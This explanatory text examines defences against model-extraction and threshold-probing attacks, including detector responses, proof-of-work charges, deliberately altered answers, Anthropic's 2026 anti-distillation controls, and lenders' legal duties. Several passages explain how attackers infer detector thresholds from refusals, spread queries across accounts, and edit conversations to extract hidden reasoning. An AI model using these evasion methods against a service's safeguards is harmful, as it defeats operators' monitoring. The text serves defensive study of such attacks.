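The right response to an alarm depends on how often alarms are wrong. The shared detector in the earlier example caught 99 probers among a million accounts and wrongly flagged about 1,000 honest customers. Closing every flagged account would shut out about ten honest customers for each prober, which is reasonable only if a prober does more than about ten times as much harm as a wrongful closure. Asking the flagged customers for another document would be reasonable even if probers did much less harm.

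| Response | Cost to the prober | Cost to a wrongly flagged customer |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the query | One query | One answer, and the time to try again |
| Close the account | The price of a new account or identity | The whole service, unless an appeal succeeds |
| Slow the account down | Time: at one application a week, the lender's prober needs two months | A week's wait for each corrected mistake |
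| Ask for proof of identity or income | Documents for every invented applicant | Minutes or days, or the loan itself for someone without papers |
| Charge more or demand computation | Money or computing time for each query | The same, unless the price depends on behaviour |
| Give coarser answers | More queries for the same precision | No score, or a less helpful explanation |
| Alter the answers | A bad copy or a wrong threshold | Wrong answers that look genuine |

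Closing accounts after an alarm deters probing only to the extent that new accounts are expensive. The image detector of Chen and colleagues raised an alarm about every 51 queries, so if a replacement account cost one dollar, closures would add about two cents per query. The operator can also give everyone coarser answers, such as answers without scores, which requires no detector. Tramèr and colleagues needed at least 20 times as many queries to copy a simple model when they couldn't see its scores.

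The lender can also respond in stages. In the worked example of Wald's test, each near-repeat multiplies the likelihood ratio by six, so two of them raise it to 36. The lender could ask for a payslip at 36 and stop accepting applications at 990. If near-repeats really made up only 5% of honest queries, at most one honest account in 36 would ever get the request. The prober would get it after the third application, when they know the cutoff only to within 5,000, and a payslip fixes the one field they have to vary. An honest applicant who forgot a bonus would get the same request and could answer it with one document.

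### What a refusal gives away

When a detector blocks a suspicious query immediately, the prober learns that this query crossed the detector's threshold and the previous one did not. The prober can then search for the threshold as easily as for the lender's income cutoff. Blacklight's threshold lies on a scale of 50 matching codes, so in principle six yes-or-no answers are enough to find it. The attackers who defeated four detectors in the 2023 re-tests learned from rejections in this way.

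Chen and colleagues suggest closing the account only after a random delay. If the delay is anywhere from one to 100 queries, the attacker loses the account and learns only that one of the last 100 queries raised the alarm. However, the delay also gives the attacker up to 100 more answers. That matters little in an attack of 14,720 queries, but the lender's prober needs only nine. Honest customers are also worse off, because they may be doing something quite different by the time the account closes and can't guess what to explain.

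Anthropic does nearly the opposite with its language models. According to *Refusals and fallback*, its guide for developers, a refusal normally names the category of rule that triggered it. One category covers prompts that ask Claude to write out its internal reasoning, as copiers do. Developers often do this innocently, for example by including a scratchpad in the format they request. The guide lists such cases and recommends asking for a short explanation instead, but copiers can read this advice too.

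Anthropic makes trial and error more expensive by charging for some refused requests even if the model wrote nothing. It says it does this to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and only in three categories where it measures few false positives. One covers help with developing competing AI models, and Anthropic acknowledges that harmless machine-learning work can trigger it too. In other categories, a customer can have a refused request passed to a different, sometimes less capable, model. The response names the model that answered, so the customer knows about the change.

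### Charging in computing time

Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, proposed requiring customers to do some computation before they receive answers, and more computation if their queries reveal more about the model.

The customer's computer has to solve a puzzle. The server sends it a string of characters, and it has to find an ending that makes the hash of the whole string begin with k zeros in binary. The computer can only try one ending after another, which takes 2ᵏ attempts on average, so each additional zero doubles the expected work. The server can check the solution with a single hash.

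To estimate how much a query reveals, the operator divides the training data among many separate models, 250 in the test on handwritten digits, and lets them vote on each picture. If nearly all of them agree, the answer hardly depends on any particular part of the data and reveals little about it. The charge depends on the probability that random noise added to the vote counts would change the winner:

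½ · Σ erfc((votes for the winner − votes for another class) / 2σ)

The sum runs over the other classes, σ is the strength of the noise, and erfc is a standard function that falls from 1 towards 0 as the lead grows. With two classes and σ = 10, the value used for the digits, the outcome of a 240 to 10 vote would almost never change, but the outcome of a 130 to 120 vote would change 24% of the time.

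The server adds up these charges for each customer and compares the total with that of a typical honest customer after the same number of queries. Each unit of difference raises the puzzle's required time by 0.75%. The table shows the total query time with and without puzzles.

| Model and customer | Queries | Without puzzles | With puzzles | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: honest customer | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 84 seconds | – |
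| Digits: copier with unrelated photographs | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 5.9 hours | 98.7% |
| Digits: copier with real digits | 8,000 | 59 seconds | 67 seconds | 99.5% |
| Objects in 10 classes: honest customer | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 182 seconds | – |
| Objects in 10 classes: copier with other objects | 30,000 | 8 minutes | 23.9 hours | 87.8% |
| Objects in 10 classes: copier with similar objects | 8,000 | 132 seconds | 163 seconds | 91.7% |

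The copier with unrelated photographs waited almost 300 times as long, but still got correct answers and a copy as good as before. The computation also costs little. At five cents an hour for a processor core, 5.9 hours cost about 30 cents and 23.9 hours about $1.20. The operator could demand much more computation, but honest customers with unusual pictures would then have to do more too. Dziedzic and colleagues assumed that honest customers send random pictures from the same source as the training data.

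Copiers who had such pictures paid no more than honest customers, and on the objects they got a better copy with fewer queries. Dziedzic and colleagues consider such pictures hard to collect, but Atli and colleagues think an attacker could find them for almost any task. An attacker could also keep each account's total low by spreading queries across many accounts. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest charging for each query separately to deal with this, but did not test it.

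At the lender, separate models would disagree most about applications near the cutoff, which is where the prober searches. Borrowers who barely qualify would get the same hard puzzles. Even at a minute each, nine puzzles would take the prober only nine minutes. A sudden jump in difficulty could also give the prober a clue that the application was close to the cutoff.

### Answers altered on purpose

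The account-aware detector of Mei and colleagues comes with a harsher response. The service answers flagged accounts with a randomly chosen class. This cut the accuracy of a copy of the ten-class model, built using photographs of other objects, from 87.1% to 10.3%, about the same as guessing. The copy's accuracy fell from 97.2% to 12.1% on digits and from 82.4% to 5.9% on flowers. Three earlier defences left the ten-class copy with an accuracy of 69% to 77%.

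Mei and colleagues set the detector's threshold so that accuracy on the training pictures would fall by only about one part in 10,000, which kept the loss in the service's own accuracy to at most 0.09 percentage points. But that loss is an average over all answers, and the random answers go to a few customers. If one customer in 1,000 received only random answers from the ten-class model, average accuracy would fall by only 0.08 points, while that customer's would fall from 94% to 10%.

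The small loss was also measured in a test where honest customers sent pictures like the training data. When the customers' digits came from another source, Mei and colleagues reported detection rates at a threshold that flagged 5% of honest queries. If the service gave random answers to that 5%, about 4.5% of honest customers' answers would be wrong for that reason alone.

A copier can easily detect random answers by including 20 pictures with known answers, because about two would come back right instead of 19. The NSA, CISA and FBI write that Chinese AI companies already use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks to detect defensive countermeasures". Subtler changes are harder to notice but spoil the copy less. An honest customer has no reason to suspect the answers and may never check them.

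One altered answer would be enough to mislead a threshold search. The prober's third application to the lender gave an income of 35,000 and was refused. If the program had falsely approved it and answered the others truthfully, the prober would have searched below 35,000 and ended up 2,300 away from the real cutoff. No puzzle of a tolerable length would hinder the prober as much. The prober could discover the error by repeating the search from another account, but that would take more applications.

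### Anthropic's results of October 2026

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that the data copiers obtained fell by 90% to 99%. The Straits Times describes the same reduction as 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens.

The Tribune describes a defence in which Anthropic controls how records of Claude's reasoning move between accounts, uses a two-stage classifier to block attempts to extract the reasoning, and restricts persistent abusers by closing accounts, capping their use and charging for blocked queries. The company banned tens of thousands of accounts and said it had turned away significant revenue.

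The restrictions on reasoning work without identifying copiers. Claude's programming interface returns the reasoning to the customer in encrypted form, and the customer's software sends it back with the next message. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, copiers had been altering earlier parts of conversations to make Claude reveal the hidden reasoning. The interface now returns an error if the conversation before the reasoning has changed. On several models, only the account that created the reasoning, or a linked account, can use it. That also makes bans more effective, because a copier can't continue the same conversations from a new account.

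This restriction also burdens honest developers. Many programs shorten long conversations, insert reminders or change the tools available to the model halfway through. Their developers may have to rewrite them or let the interface discard the earlier reasoning, which can make the model write considerably more, raising the cost. Anthropic introduced the check on most models only for accounts created since 31 August 2026, because it sees the most copying among new accounts. On its two newest models, the check applies to everyone.

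Anthropic attributes the fall in extracted reasoning to restricting access. The same restriction would apply to a copier whose queries looked ordinary, so the fall doesn't show how well Anthropic can recognise copiers. The classifier has a published false-positive rate below 0.1%, but no published detection rate. Anthropic also hasn't said how much of the fall came from bans.

The 0.1% has no stated unit, but it may refer to requests, since the classifier blocks individual attempts. If so, a customer who sends 10,000 requests a day could have up to ten wrongly refused. The errors would probably fall mostly on a few customers, though, because a customer whose standard prompt contains a scratchpad sends it with every request. Such a customer could lose the whole service for a while but could fix the problem by changing one prompt. If the 0.1% refers to accounts instead, and Anthropic closed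 the ones it wrongly flagged, changing a prompt would not help their owners.

Customers can appeal against a ban. From January to June 2026, Anthropic received about 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or roughly one for every ten appeals. These figures cover bans of every kind, so they don't show how often Anthropic wrongly accused people of copying. They also leave out mistaken bans that people never appealed.

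### The wrongly suspected borrower

In September 2026 the three US agencies advised AI companies to "subtly alter responses for suspected malicious distillation attempts". They did not address lenders, but a lender worried about probing might do the same. Suppose an honest applicant with an income of 37,800, whom the lender would normally approve, corrects a form several times and triggers the detector. The program answers "refused" to mislead a supposed prober. The applicant may give up or borrow elsewhere at a higher rate, without learning that the lender never assessed the last application.

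In the United States this would be hard to do lawfully. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally gives a lender 30 days to notify an applicant of a decision. A refused applicant is entitled to the specific principal reasons, and saying that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. A lender that refused someone on suspicion of probing therefore could not lawfully cite low income instead, and giving the true reason would reveal the detector.

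The commentary does not require the lender to explain how each factor counted against the applicant. A lender that asked for a payslip and received none could truthfully write that it was unable to verify the applicant's income, without revealing the cutoff. If the refusal was based on a report from a credit bureau or similar agency, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to name the agency, and the applicant can dispute errors in the report. Federal law gives applicants no general right to have a person review an automated refusal.

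Card payments are different because Regulation B generally does not treat a declined purchase as a refusal of credit that needs an explanation. A bank that suspects card testing can therefore decline a working card without saying why, and the tester can't tell that card from an invalid one. If the bank declines an honest donor by mistake, one payment fails, and the donor can try again later or call the bank.

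EU law gives loan applicants more ways to object. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Where such decisions are allowed because a contract requires them or the applicant consented, the applicant can ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit bureau's score can itself count as such a decision if lenders rely on it heavily. The same reasoning could apply to a probing score that a bureau sold to many lenders.

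The applicant can also ask for meaningful information about the logic behind the decision. In a 2025 case about a refused mobile phone contract, the court held that a company can't meet this request by handing over a complicated formula. It suggested that it might be enough to tell the person to what extent different data would have changed the result. For the lender, that explanation could reveal the income cutoff, which is what the prober wants. A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the applicant's interest against the company's.

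Two newer laws add to these rights. Since 20 November 2026, national laws under the revised Consumer Credit Directive have had to let consumers request a human review if a lender assessed their creditworthiness automatically. The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made with high-risk systems, although the European Commission proposed in 2025 to postpone the rules for such systems. The Act counts credit scoring as high-risk but exempts systems for detecting financial fraud, and a lender might argue that its probing detector is exempt.

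These EU rights belong to individuals, so they would not help a company that an AI provider wrongly accuses of copying. That company would depend mainly on its contract and the provider's appeals process.

A lender can have staff review alarms more easily than a large AI service can. In the first detector example, the lender flagged about 100 honest accounts and nine probers a month. An employee who spent 20 minutes on each would need about 36 hours a month. To meet the EU standard, the employee would need the authority to change the decision and would have to consider what the applicant said.
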